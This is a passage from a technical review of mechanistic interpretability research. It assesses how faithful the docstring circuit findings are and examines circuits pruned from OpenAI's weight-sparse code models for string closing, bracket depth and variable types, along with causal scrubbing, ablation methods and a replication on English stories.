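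The search starts with the heads that contribute most to the output, then looks for the heads that contribute most to those, and so on. After each round, it discards any head whose removal improves the circuit's score. The search takes seconds, whereas ACDC often takes hours on the tasks that Hsu and colleagues studied.

They compared their circuit with Heimersheim and Janiak's original eight heads and their later eleven-head version:

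| Heads kept | Mean logit difference | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.661 | 100% |
| Original eight heads | 2.884 | 54% |
| Eleven heads | 3.524 | 66% |
| Circuit from contextual decomposition | 3.235 | 57% |

The logit difference is defined as before, but Hsu and colleagues included only prompts that the full model gets right. This selection guarantees the full model's score of 100 per cent and raises the logit differences, so these figures cannot be compared with those from ACDC or with the 42 per cent that the eight heads scored in the original study.

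The original eight heads keep 79 per cent of the model's average logit difference but lose 46 per cent of its right answers. The new circuit scores between the eight heads and the eleven heads on both measures. Its advantage of three percentage points over the eight heads is small for a test on no more than 100 prompts, and the new circuit also has more heads.

The published circuit contains heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 2.3, 3.0 and 3.6. Unlike the hand-made circuit, it omits heads 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 are probably absent for the same reason as in ACDC's circuit. The absence of head 2.0 is more important because, in the hand-made account, this head carries `size` to the position of `files`, and without it the argument mover heads should have nothing to match.

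The list may contain a misprint. Head 1.4 appears twice among the ten entries, which leaves nine different heads, but Hsu and colleagues give the circuit's size as 31.3 per cent of the model, which is ten of its 32 heads. The missing head could be 2.0.

If head 2.0 really is absent, the rules for attention may explain why. In an attention score, the query and the key each have a relevant and an irrelevant part:

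(*q*<sub>rel</sub> + *q*<sub>irr</sub>) · (*k*<sub>rel</sub> + *k*<sub>irr</sub>)

Hsu and colleagues count only *q*<sub>rel</sub> · *k*<sub>rel</sub> as relevant. Head 2.0 contributes to the keys of heads 3.0 and 3.6, but the matching queries come from head 1.4. When the search traces the effect of head 2.0, it therefore counts the product of these queries and keys as irrelevant, and it could underestimate the head's effect even if the circuit depends on it. This is an inference from the equations that Hsu and colleagues do not discuss. Removing head 2.0 from the hand-made circuit and adding it to theirs would test this directly.

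### Changing the ablation method

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the docstring circuit by disabling either whole heads or single connections, using either resample or mean ablation. They also compared a circuit that could work at every token position with one limited to the positions Heimersheim and Janiak specified.

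When Miller and colleagues disabled single connections, the circuit gave considerably more right answers with mean ablation than with resample ablation. The original study had disabled whole heads and used resample ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that the original researchers might have trusted their circuit much less if they had used resample ablation on single connections, and more if they had used mean ablation.

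A likely reason for the difference is that resampling inserts a competing answer. If the corrupted prompt has `user` where the normal one has `files`, the disabled connections may carry information about `user` to the later heads. An average over many prompts mixes many names, so none stands out. The circuit then only has to produce a signal for `files`, whereas with resampling it must also overcome a signal for a wrong name.

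Confining the circuit to its specified positions also lowered its scores greatly, whether the researchers disabled heads or connections. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuit does significant computation at other positions. This is a more serious problem for the proposed mechanism than a drop in score under one kind of ablation, because the mechanism depends on where each step takes place. If the heads also need other positions to give the right answer, the account leaves out part of what they do.

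The probability that the circuit assigned to the right name also varied widely between prompts. An average score can therefore mix prompts on which the circuit matches the model well with prompts on which it does not.

Setting the disabled values to zero changes the task further, because a circuit must then recognise the docstring format as well as choose the name. When Conmy and colleagues repeated their logit-difference search using zeros and the same threshold, it returned 177 connections instead of 98, with a KL divergence of 3.35 and a logit difference of about −2.9. Both are much worse than before, even though the circuit is larger.

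Subnetwork probing, another search method in the comparison, uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. It was even more sensitive to whether removed activations were replaced with zeros or with activations from corrupted prompts. With corrupted prompts and KL divergence, its area under the curve for docstring connections was 0.937. With zeros it was 0.428, slightly worse than a random ranking.

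### Statistical tests

None of these scores has an obvious pass mark, so Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They used the same set-up as Conmy and colleagues.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model on each prompt. If they perform equally well, each should have the higher logit difference about half the time, and Shi and colleagues accepted anything from 40 to 60 per cent. The docstring circuit scored higher than the model on only 10 per cent of prompts, so it failed. The test does not measure how far apart the scores are, so a circuit that was always very slightly worse would also fail. But the mean logit difference fell from 0.48 to −1.6 in the ACDC comparison, which shows that this circuit is more than slightly worse.

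For the independence test, Shi and colleagues removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining model's scores still varied with the full model's. They did (p = 0.01), so the rest of the model retains some information relevant to the task. The line-counting procedure, which the circuit does not include, could explain this result. So could a general preference for certain words as argument names, which would affect both sets of scores even if the model had no second procedure.

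The third property is minimality, meaning that the circuit contains no unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed a connection from one of these paths. Removing a connection from the real circuit should change the score more than most of these removals. The paper's main text reports that the docstring circuit passed this test, but an appendix reports that it failed and that fewer than half of its connections had a significant effect. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the result is not evidence for or against the circuit.

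Two less demanding tests compared the circuit with random ones. The circuit's 37 connections are less than 3 per cent of the model's total, but it reproduced the model's scores better than random circuits containing 30 per cent. Removing it also did significantly more damage than removing the same number of other connections chosen at random. Both results are good evidence that Heimersheim and Janiak found components that matter for the task.

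However, the damage was not significantly greater than from removing random sets of the same size from the whole model. These random sets can include parts of the circuit. Shi and colleagues suggest that every connection in a circuit may be essential, so that losing one is as harmful as losing them all. For docstrings, this explanation depends on the disputed minimality result, because it cannot be right if more than half of the circuit's connections are unnecessary.

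### Finding the same components again

Researchers now have many more search methods to try, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen of them in one software library, along with six diagnostics for the circuits they find. If several of these methods also returned heads 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, there would be stronger evidence that the heads matter on these prompts. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than independent discoveries, because the searches would share a model and probably the same kind of corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues add that overlap with a reference circuit can be misleading if researchers found that circuit with a different ablation method.

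Even a perfect match between ACDC's circuit and the hand-made one would not show that the components carry out the algorithm that Heimersheim and Janiak assigned to them. ACDC keeps the connection from head 1.4 to the query of head 3.0 because replacing its value changes the output. It would keep the connection whether head 3.0 used `size` to find the argument that follows it or to avoid repeating `size` itself. ACDC's output also doesn't distinguish the two jobs of head 1.4, because the search treated each head as one component across all token positions.

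## Pruning models trained with few weights: strings, brackets and variable types

Heimersheim and Janiak worked out the two jobs of head 1.4 in a model that was already trained. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models whose components have very few connections, hoping that each component would do less and be easier to understand. They then traced by hand the circuits for closing a string, choosing a closing bracket and tracking a variable's type.

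In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues call these numbers residual channels. Many researchers suspect that dense models store more concepts than they have components by spreading each concept over many components, which is called superposition. Under superposition, a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. A neuron in a weight-sparse model can connect to only a few residual channels, which makes it hard to spread a concept widely.

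### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their training data was about 35 billion tokens of Python generated by two later OpenAI models. Ten billion came from deliberately simple and repetitive code, and the rest was closer to the full range of Python. Most of the models have eight layers, a residual stream 2,048 channels wide and a context of 256 tokens. Their attention heads have only 16 channels each, so a layer can contain more than a hundred heads.

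The only large change to training is an extra operation after every update:

```
for each weight matrix:
    keep the weights with the largest absolute values
    set all the others to zero
```

Every matrix keeps the same proportion of its weights. This proportion falls gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The model also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at many points inside each layer. A separate dense table adds a score for each possible next token based only on the latest token, so the remaining weights don't have to store common word pairs.

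With the total number of weights held constant, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

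### Twenty tasks with two possible answers

To compare circuits, the team wrote 20 small Python tasks. In each one the model has to choose between two continuations, and the prompts come in pairs with opposite answers. These are some of them:

| What decides the answer | Possible continuations |
|---|---|
| Whether a double or a single quote opened the string | `")` or `')` |
| Whether a list is nested | `]]` or `]` |
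| Whether a variable started as a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| Whether a loop is a `for` or a `while` loop | `in` or `:` |
| Whether earlier arguments in a definition have default values | `=None` or the end of the definition |
| Whether the code is inside a dictionary or a list | `:` or a comma |

The suite also has a task on indentation after a `for` line. All the tasks are easy for a programmer. Several depend on a single earlier token, so a circuit can score well on them by finding that token, even if the general Python rule is more complicated.

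### Pruning to the smallest circuit

The circuits are much finer-grained than the docstring circuit. A node can be one neuron, one residual channel at the point where a layer reads or writes it, or one query, key or value channel of an attention head. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

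For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes that still gives good answers. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the normal value of node *i*, and let *μ<sub>i</sub>* be its average over the training data. A switch *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the circuit keeps the node and 0 if it does not. The pruned model then uses

*m<sub>i</sub>* *x<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *m<sub>i</sub>*) *μ<sub>i</sub>*

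in place of *x<sub>i</sub>*. This is mean ablation, applied to every discarded node at once. The same switches apply to all prompts and all token positions. The search adjusts them to minimise

task loss + *c* Σ<sub>i</sub> *m<sub>i</sub>*

where *c* sets the penalty for each node. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so the search calculates its gradients as though the switch were a smooth curve. Afterwards it picks the number of nodes that just reaches the target, which is usually a task loss of 0.15.

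The task loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right continuation. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent, while assigning the two continuations equal probability would result in a loss of 0.69. Before measuring the final loss, the team rescaled and shifted the pruned model's logits because its probabilities were often badly calibrated. They were unsure whether this step is justified in general.

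The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code, when the circuits were compared at equal task loss. Size was measured mainly by the number of edges, which somewhat favours sparse models. Ten channels and ten neurons can have 100 edges between them in a dense model, but only about one if 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a replication on English text, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models in most comparisons. But it disputes that the circuits describe the original model.

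When the researchers ablated only the circuit, performance on the tasks fell sharply. The circuits are therefore necessary, as well as sufficient when the rest of the model is held at its average activations. But the search selects circuits for correct answers and does not compare them with the full model, unlike ACDC when it uses KL divergence. A pruned circuit could therefore compute the same answers differently from the full model.

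Explaining each of the three small circuits took the team about a researcher-day. They removed leftover nodes by hand and used activation patching to check their descriptions of the remaining ones. They picked these circuits because they looked simple, so the rest of the suite is probably harder to explain.

The circuits also come from two different models. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the string circuit belongs to an older model that the team trained at several levels of sparsity at once. That model has 118 million weights, counting the zeros. The other two circuits belong to a model with 475 million weights, which anyone can download as OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

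### Closing a string

For strings that start right after a parenthesis, as in `print("hello`, the rule for the closing quote is:

```
opening = the token that opened the current string
if opening is (": return ")
if opening is (': return ')
```

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues are confident that it shows how the model closes strings on this task. The circuit works in two stages.

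1. At the opening quote, two neurons in layer 0 combine the token's embedding into two signals. One residual channel, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. Another, the quote-type channel, is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
2. At the end of the unfinished string, head 10.82 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote-type channel as its value. It therefore attends to the opening quote and copies the type from there. A positive result raises the logit of `")`, and a negative one raises that of `')`.

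One of the two channels gives the head the quote's position, and the other gives its kind. Because both kinds of quote share a detector, the head doesn't need a different query for each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists five residual channels, two neurons, one query–key channel and one value channel. These nine parts make 12 nodes because queries and keys count separately, as do writing to a channel and reading from it.

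A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the copying works. Suppose that the quote detector is 1 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens, and that the query is 6. The softmax gives the opening quote a weight of

*e*<sup>6</sup> / (*e*<sup>6</sup> + 9) ≈ 0.98

If the quote-type channel is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.98 and −0.98 respectively. The words inside the string hardly affect this output.

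The query carries almost no information, since it has about the same positive value whatever the last token is. To check this, the researchers fixed it at one value throughout the training data. This raised the loss on ordinary code only about a sixth as much as setting the query to zero did.

This circuit does well on the first two of the four questions. Its 12 nodes complete the task almost perfectly when all other nodes are fixed at their average values, and OpenAI reports that the model fails when the circuit's few edges are deleted. A dedicated channel holds the type of the opening quote, which is the intermediate quantity the rule requires. The channel that head 10.82 writes to seems to have the same meaning outside the task. Across the training data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. However, the researchers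 chose this example for its clarity and say that some of the other nodes have less consistent meanings.

Whether the circuit follows the rule on harder inputs is less clear. Consider two lines of code, the first complete and the second unfinished:

```
print("hello")
print('goodbye
```

The rule uses only the quote that opened the current string and returns `')`. In the circuit as Gao and colleagues drew it, the quote detector depends only on the token, so `("` and `('` would receive equal attention. Their types would then cancel out, and the head's output would not clearly indicate either one. This is an inference from the diagram, and the researchers report no test of it. The full model may avoid the problem, for example by giving later quotes larger keys or by using the closing quote on the first line to cancel its opening quote. In ordinary code, the output channel returns to about zero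 outside strings, which suggests that the model does something of this kind.

The nine edges explain nearly all of a narrow task. They match the rule when the text contains one string that starts after a parenthesis, but they do not show how the model decides which string is still open.

### Measuring bracket depth by an average

In the bracket task, the model chooses between `]` for a flat list and `]]` for a nested one. The tokeniser has single tokens for `]]` and for a bracket followed by a comma. A plain `]` is therefore unlikely in the middle of a nested list, where a comma normally follows each row.

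Since the task has only one type of bracket, a stack would hold nothing but copies of `[`, and its height would be the only useful information. The stack rule reduces to a counter:

```
depth = 0
for each token so far that is not in a comment or a string:
    add 1 to depth for each [ in the token
    subtract 1 from depth for each ] in the token
if depth is 2: return ]]
otherwise: return ]
```

The circuit that Gao and colleagues describe estimates depth differently:

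1. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, which act as open-bracket detectors.
2. In layer 2, one value channel of head 2.125 adds up the three detectors. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are the same everywhere, so it attends equally to every token so far. Its output is the average of the detector over the whole text, which it writes to a channel that the researchers call "list depth".
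3. In layer 4, head 4.80 reads the average through its query and turns it into a yes-or-no signal. If the average is high enough, the head writes to another channel, which raises the logit of `]]`.

The output of head 2.125 is proportional to *b*/*n*, where *b* is the number of open-bracket tokens and *n* is the number of tokens so far. This fraction varies smoothly, but the answer has to change abruptly between a flat list and a nested one, so the model needs a further step.

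Head 4.80 makes the abrupt change with an attention sink, an extra term in the softmax that absorbs attention but supplies nothing to copy. Let *s* be the head's score for a token and *z* the score of the sink. With only one token to compete against the sink, that token's share of the attention is

*e<sup>s</sup>* / (*e<sup>s</sup>* + *e<sup>z</sup>*)

The share rises from close to zero when *s* is well below *z* to close to one when *s* is well above *z*. A higher average raises *s* because the query contains the average.

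The following figures are illustrative, not measured from the model. In this example, each open bracket counts as 1, *s* is 80 times the average and *z* is 10.

| Text so far | Average | Score *s* | Share of attention | Circuit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list: two open brackets in 12 tokens | 0.167 | 13.3 | 97% | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list: one open bracket in 12 tokens | 0.083 | 6.7 | 3% | `]`, correct |
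| Long nested list: two open brackets in 40 tokens | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.2% | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a stray bracket: two open brackets in 12 tokens | 0.167 | 13.3 | 97% | `]]`, wrong |

The circuit separates flat and nested lists of 12 tokens with a threshold of 0.125, between the first two averages. It cannot adjust this threshold for longer texts. The long nested list has a lower average than the short flat one, although it is more deeply nested.

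The researchers say they are reasonably confident in this account for the task's prompts. The version they describe has seven nodes and four edges, but they obtained it by removing parts that seemed redundant and scaling up the rest. The pruned circuit also had 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7. One head in layer 3 does essentially the same averaging as head 2.125, and another copies its result.

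To check that the layer 3 heads only amplified the average, the team replaced the heads' contribution with a multiple of layer 2's output plus a constant. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. The replacement therefore reproduces most of the heads' effect on the loss. The short description captures the main operation but leaves out details that affect the model on other code.

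### Two mistakes that the average predicts

Brackets unrelated to the current list should affect an average over all tokens. Gao and colleagues tested this with a comment that ends in an open bracket, placed above a flat list that begins `values = [5, 3, 11`. The model closed the list with `]]` because the stray bracket had raised the average enough for the model to treat the list as nested.

The average should also fall as a list grows. The researchers tested this on the complete model, rather than the pruned circuit, using nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists became longer, the activation in the "list depth" channel fell and the model became less likely to produce `]]`. Eventually it preferred the incorrect `]`. They call this "context dilution".

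These results are stronger evidence than the circuit's score on the original task, because the researchers used the circuit to find unusual inputs that should cause mistakes, and the model then made those mistakes. In the experiment on list length, the channel that should cause the mistake also changed along with the answers, so the complete model probably relies on the average too.

However, the failure on long lists is stronger evidence against a bracket counter than the mistake in the first example. A simple counter that had not learned to ignore comments would also find two open brackets in the first example. The failure on long lists is inconsistent with a counter because numbers and commas never change its depth. A stack would also return the same answer after 70 elements as after three.

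Combining the two experiments would distinguish even more clearly between a model that averages and one that counts every bracket, including those in comments. After a stray bracket in a comment, a flat list of 12 tokens might have an average of 0.167, which is above the threshold, but the average would fall below it again as the list grew. An averaging model should then return to the right answer, `]`, while a counting model would still output `]]`. Gao and colleagues do not report this experiment.

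A counter subtracts one at each closing bracket, but closing brackets have no role in the circuit as described. If an unfinished `b = [3, 4` follows `a = [1, 2]`, the code contains two open-bracket tokens but only one open list, and the described circuit would treat it much like a nested list. The reported failure used an unmatched bracket, so it does not show whether the full model also makes this mistake or subtracts closed brackets in some other way.

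Length should matter less when a nested list has many short rows, because each row adds another open bracket. If every row takes five tokens and one of them is `[`, the average stays near 0.2 however many rows there are. The dilution should therefore be worst when a single row is long. This is again a prediction from the description, and testing it would show whether the circuit measures current depth or only how common open brackets are.

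Similarly capable dense models also failed on long nested lists, so the weakness does not come from sparse training alone. The dense models may not average brackets in the same way, though, since other mechanisms can also become less reliable over long distances. More generally, Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to have high losses on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting weights.

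The circuit gives the right answers on the task's own prompts, and removing the pruned circuits damages performance across the suite. But the circuit computes a density as its intermediate quantity, not a depth or a stack, and on long lists its answer differs from the rule's. The evidence is stronger for this circuit than for the other two, and it indicates that the model follows a shortcut.

### Remembering whether a variable is a set or a string

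The variable-type task requires the model to use information from an earlier assignment. A prompt might look like this:

```
current = set()
for item in items:
    check(item)
current
```

Sets have an `add` method, so the right continuation is `.add`. If the first line were `current = ""`, the variable would hold a string and the right continuation would be `+=`. This is a small part of the lookup rule, since the model needs only the type of the value:

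```
find the last line that assigns to the queried name
if its right-hand side is set(): return .add
if its right-hand side is "": return +=
```

Gao and colleagues examined a version of the task in which the variable is always called `current`. From inspecting the pruned circuit, they believe that it uses two attention heads:

1. Head 4.73 attends to recent tokens. At `set()` or `""`, it copies the embedding of the name `current` to that position. The position now holds both the value and the name of the variable.
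2. Head 6.26 works at the last `current`. It uses the name as its query and the copied name as its key, so it attends to the position of `set()` or `""`. It copies the value from there to the end of the prompt, where the model reads off the right continuation.

As in the docstring circuit, an early head attaches a name to a later position, and a later head finds that position by matching the name. Here the early head moves the name across an equals sign instead of a comma.

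Gao and colleagues are less confident about this account than about the other two. They present the circuit as only partly interpretable, and OpenAI describes it as harder to explain completely. The two heads use seven channels in all, four for queries and keys and three for values. The researchers do not say what each channel contributes, and they call their diagram a rough schematic.

The ablation results for the whole suite suggest that the model would fail without this circuit, but the paper does not give a separate result for the two heads. It also does not report an experiment that changes the copied name while leaving the value in place, which would directly test whether the name is an intermediate quantity. If the account is right, replacing `current` with another name at the position of `set()` should stop head 6.26 from finding `set()`.

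Using one fixed name makes the task easier than general variable lookup. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the variable's initial value, so a model could answer both correctly by checking whether `set()` occurs anywhere in the text, without connecting it to a name. The name channels in the pruned circuit suggest that the model does more than this, but with only one name, they might mainly mark where `current` was assigned.

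Reassignment would be a more demanding test, and Gao and colleagues do not report one. Here are three programs for which the rule's answer is clear and the circuit's answer can be inferred from its description:

| Earlier lines | Queried name | Rule's answer | What the described circuit should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `current = set()`, then `name = ""` | `current` | `.add` | Choose `.add`, since only `set()` carries the name `current` |
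| `current = set()`, then `current = ""` | `current` | `+=` | Find two matches, with no stated way to prefer the later one |
| `current = set()`, then `other = current` | `other` | `.add` | Find the word `current` instead of a set or a string |

The first program would test whether the circuit really uses names. For the second, head 6.26 would have to favour recent tokens. Gao and colleagues mention that some key channels in their models grow steadily through the text and so favour later tokens, but they do not say whether this head's keys do. The third program requires another lookup, of the kind that Wu and colleagues trained their model to perform, which the two-head account does not include.

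The circuit therefore fits the lookup rule when there is one variable with one assignment. According to the authors' reading of the weights, it uses the variable's name to find its value. There is no evidence that it finds the most recent value when a variable is assigned more than once.

### Single weights on ordinary code

The search for each of the three circuits began with a task. Gao and colleagues hope researchers will eventually be able to read circuits from the weights alone, by working out what each node represents and following its connections. How hard this would be depends partly on how many connections the nodes have outside the circuit.

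The neurons and attention channels in the circuit for closing strings have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The authors think they could have found this circuit without the task. The six channels in the short description of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the parts the description leaves out have another 1,217. The channels for variable types have 100 edges. The authors doubt they could have traced the bracket circuit or the variable-type circuit without task prompts.

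In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked at single weights without choosing a task first. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of one of the sparse code models and set each to zero in turn. For each weight, they collected the tokens at which the model's predictions changed most and had a language model write short Python functions to describe when the weight matters. A function might pick out letters that follow a quotation mark.

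They scored each function by restoring the weight only at the tokens the function selected, and then only at the other tokens. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it at the selected tokens leaves 0.002 of that increase, the function accounts for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.009, the other tokens account for only 10 per cent. The function's score is 80 per cent, the lower of 80 and 100 − 10 = 90. A weight passed if its best function scored at least 75 per cent and selected no more than half of all tokens.

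A weight counted as robustly interpretable if its function kept a high average score on ten new samples of text. In the sparse code model, 15 per cent of the sampled weights met this standard. The figure was 9.6 per cent for a sparse model trained on short stories, 1.5 per cent for a dense model with the same architecture and training text as the sparse story model, and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity.

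Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe when a weight matters, which is less than explaining what it computes. Even by this weaker standard, about 85 per cent of the sampled weights in the code model had no short description that reliably held on new text. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, but most still cannot be matched to a simple condition like those in the string circuit.

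## Whether pruned circuits describe the original model

The pruning search looks for a small set of nodes that solves a task when every other node is held constant. These nodes may also solve the task in the original model, or they may form a mechanism that works only because the nodes that would interfere with it are held constant. In the second case, even a clear description of the circuit would be wrong about the original model.

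### Evidence for the circuits

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found are both sufficient and necessary for the tasks under mean ablation. Removing a larger and more accurate circuit does slightly more damage. If the search had built a mechanism from nodes the model doesn't normally use for the task, removing them should have done little damage.

The bracket circuit has stronger support. Its description implied that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. The unpruned model made this error, so pruning cannot have caused it.

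In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained four-layer sparse models alongside a dense one, and trained simple maps, called "bridges", to translate activations between the models. In one sparse model, they chose a channel from the pruned circuit that encoded whether an opening quote was single or double. They calculated the difference in the channel's value between the two quote types, translated it with a bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

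The researchers also changed a channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. On code ending in `return True`, this made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker. These results support the roles of two hand-picked channels but do not test a whole circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues say that they validate the circuits "with considerable rigor". In an appendix, they acknowledge that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published by an AI safety organisation in 2022, describes the method. Researchers first state what each part of a circuit represents. They then replace activations wherever their account implies that the replacement should make no difference:

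```
scrub(node, prompt):
    if node is the model's input: return prompt
    for each input of the node:
        if the account gives that input a meaning:
            other = random prompt with the same value of that meaning
            use scrub(input, other)
        otherwise:
            use the input's value on a random prompt
    return the node's output for these inputs
```

In the string circuit, for example, one channel supposedly holds the type of the opening quote. On the prompt `print("hello`, causal scrubbing may replace the channel's value with its value on `print("error`, because both strings open with a double quote. It replaces the values of nodes outside the circuit with their values on random prompts, including ones with single quotes. It starts at the output and works backwards, making many such replacements in one run. If the account of the circuit is right, the model's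 average performance should hardly change.

The test sets two conditions:

1. Activations with the same claimed meaning must be interchangeable.
2. A node with no claimed role must be replaceable by any value it takes on the training data.

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits meet the condition on interchangeable activations for some tasks but not others. One difficulty is that a node may carry information in the size of its activation as well as in whether it is active. To measure this, they replaced every node in a circuit with a switch that outputs *l* if the normal activation is below (*l* + *r*)/2 and *r* otherwise.

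The circuits started with a task loss of 0.15. When on/off switches replaced their nodes, the average loss rose to roughly 0.25 to 0.5, depending on the model's size and sparsity. Guessing between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69. Many circuits therefore depend on how strongly their nodes are active. In the bracket circuit, for example, one node has three meaningful levels of activity, which correspond to text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

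The result of causal scrubbing on the bracket circuit should also depend on what the "list depth" channel is claimed to hold. Suppose that open brackets make up 0.167 of the tokens in a short nested list and 0.05 in a long one of the same depth. If the channel held depth, swapping its values between the two lists would not affect the circuit's choice. But inserting the lower value into the short list should make the circuit choose `]` instead of `]]`. If the channel is instead claimed to hold the proportion of open brackets, the test swaps values only between texts with the same proportion, and the circuit should do better. Causal scrubbing could therefore distinguish a channel that holds depth, as a counter would need, from one that holds the proportion used by the shortcut. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a reported result.

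A circuit can also pass the test too easily, because an account that makes few specific claims permits few replacements. Redwood Research points out that the method checks only whether supposedly equivalent activations can be swapped, which is not enough to rule out every wrong account.

### Mean ablation as a weaker check

Mean ablation gives each discarded node one fixed value, while causal scrubbing requires the circuit to work with any value the node takes on the training data. In early results, Gao and colleagues found this requirement much harder to meet than the one set by mean ablation, even when they left out causal scrubbing's condition on interchangeable activations.

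Redwood Research objects that mean ablation, which replaces the activations of discarded nodes with their averages, can put a model into states that no real input produces. It can also affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model needs. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states matter only if the circuit depends on the discarded nodes, and that such states should harm performance much more often than they help. Mean ablation should therefore rarely make a circuit look better than it is. They also remove the circuit itself to check that the model needs it.

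This reply would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen which nodes to discard without looking at the loss. The pruning search repeatedly adjusts this choice to lower the loss, so it could find the unusual combinations in which unnatural values help.

### Prompt pairs that share a variable name

Mean ablation nevertheless has an advantage over activation patching between paired prompts. In one version of the variable-type task, the variable's name differs from pair to pair but is the same within each pair. One pair might look like this:

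| Information carried by a node | `total = set()` | `total = ""` | Effect of exchanging the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variable's initial value | a set | a string | The answer changes |
| The variable's name | `total` | `total` | Nothing changes |

The model may need the variable name to find the right assignment, but both prompts use `total`, so patching leaves the name unchanged. A search that fills discarded nodes with values from the other prompt can therefore drop the step that copies the name without hurting performance. The remaining circuit contains the head that fetches `set()` but not the information that head uses to find it.

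Mean ablation replaces the name with an average over ordinary code, which mixes many names. A later head can then no longer match `total`, so the search has to keep the copying step. This also works when every prompt uses the name `current`, because the average does not come from the task's prompts. Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores much easier to get but produced circuits they called "qualitatively unsatisfying". Heimersheim and Janiak similarly missed head 0.2 in their docstring experiments because `param` never changed.

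### A replication on English stories

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which tests whether the pruning method recovers what a model does. He trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens from SimpleStories, a dataset of English stories. The sparse models had residual streams of 1,024, 3,072 or 4,096 channels, and between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights were nonzero.

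He used three tasks:

| Task | Example | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Match a pronoun to a name | `when leo ran to the beach,` | `he` |
| Match a pronoun to the first of two names | `when rita was at the house, alex hugged` | `her` |
| End a sentence | `why do you want that key` | `?` |

Drori's pruning method closely followed Gao and colleagues', except that he set discarded nodes to zero rather than to their mean, because this usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. The circuits looked interpretable, but four experiments suggested that they did not describe the original model.

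Drori also tested pruning on a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right continuation was `is` after a male name and `when` after a female one, as in `when leo went to the woods, is`. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means it typically gave the "right" word a probability above 95 per cent. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but a small circuit with a low loss does not prove that the original model performs the task.

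One pruned circuit for the real pronoun task left out how its only attention head had found the name in the original model. In the original model, the head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes were strongly active at names and almost inactive elsewhere.

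**Changed roles.** Some nodes behaved differently once the rest of the model was missing:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651, in the two-name task | Negative at female names | Positive at male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, node 244, in the two-name task | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
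| Layer 1 MLP output, node 1455, in the sentence task | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | At the last token, does not show whether the sentence is a question |

In the two-name task, the rule is to choose the pronoun that matches the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders, where the shortcut of choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name gives the same answers. On a new prompt with two names of the same gender, such as `when rita was at the house, mia hugged`, the rule gives `her` and the shortcut gives `him`.

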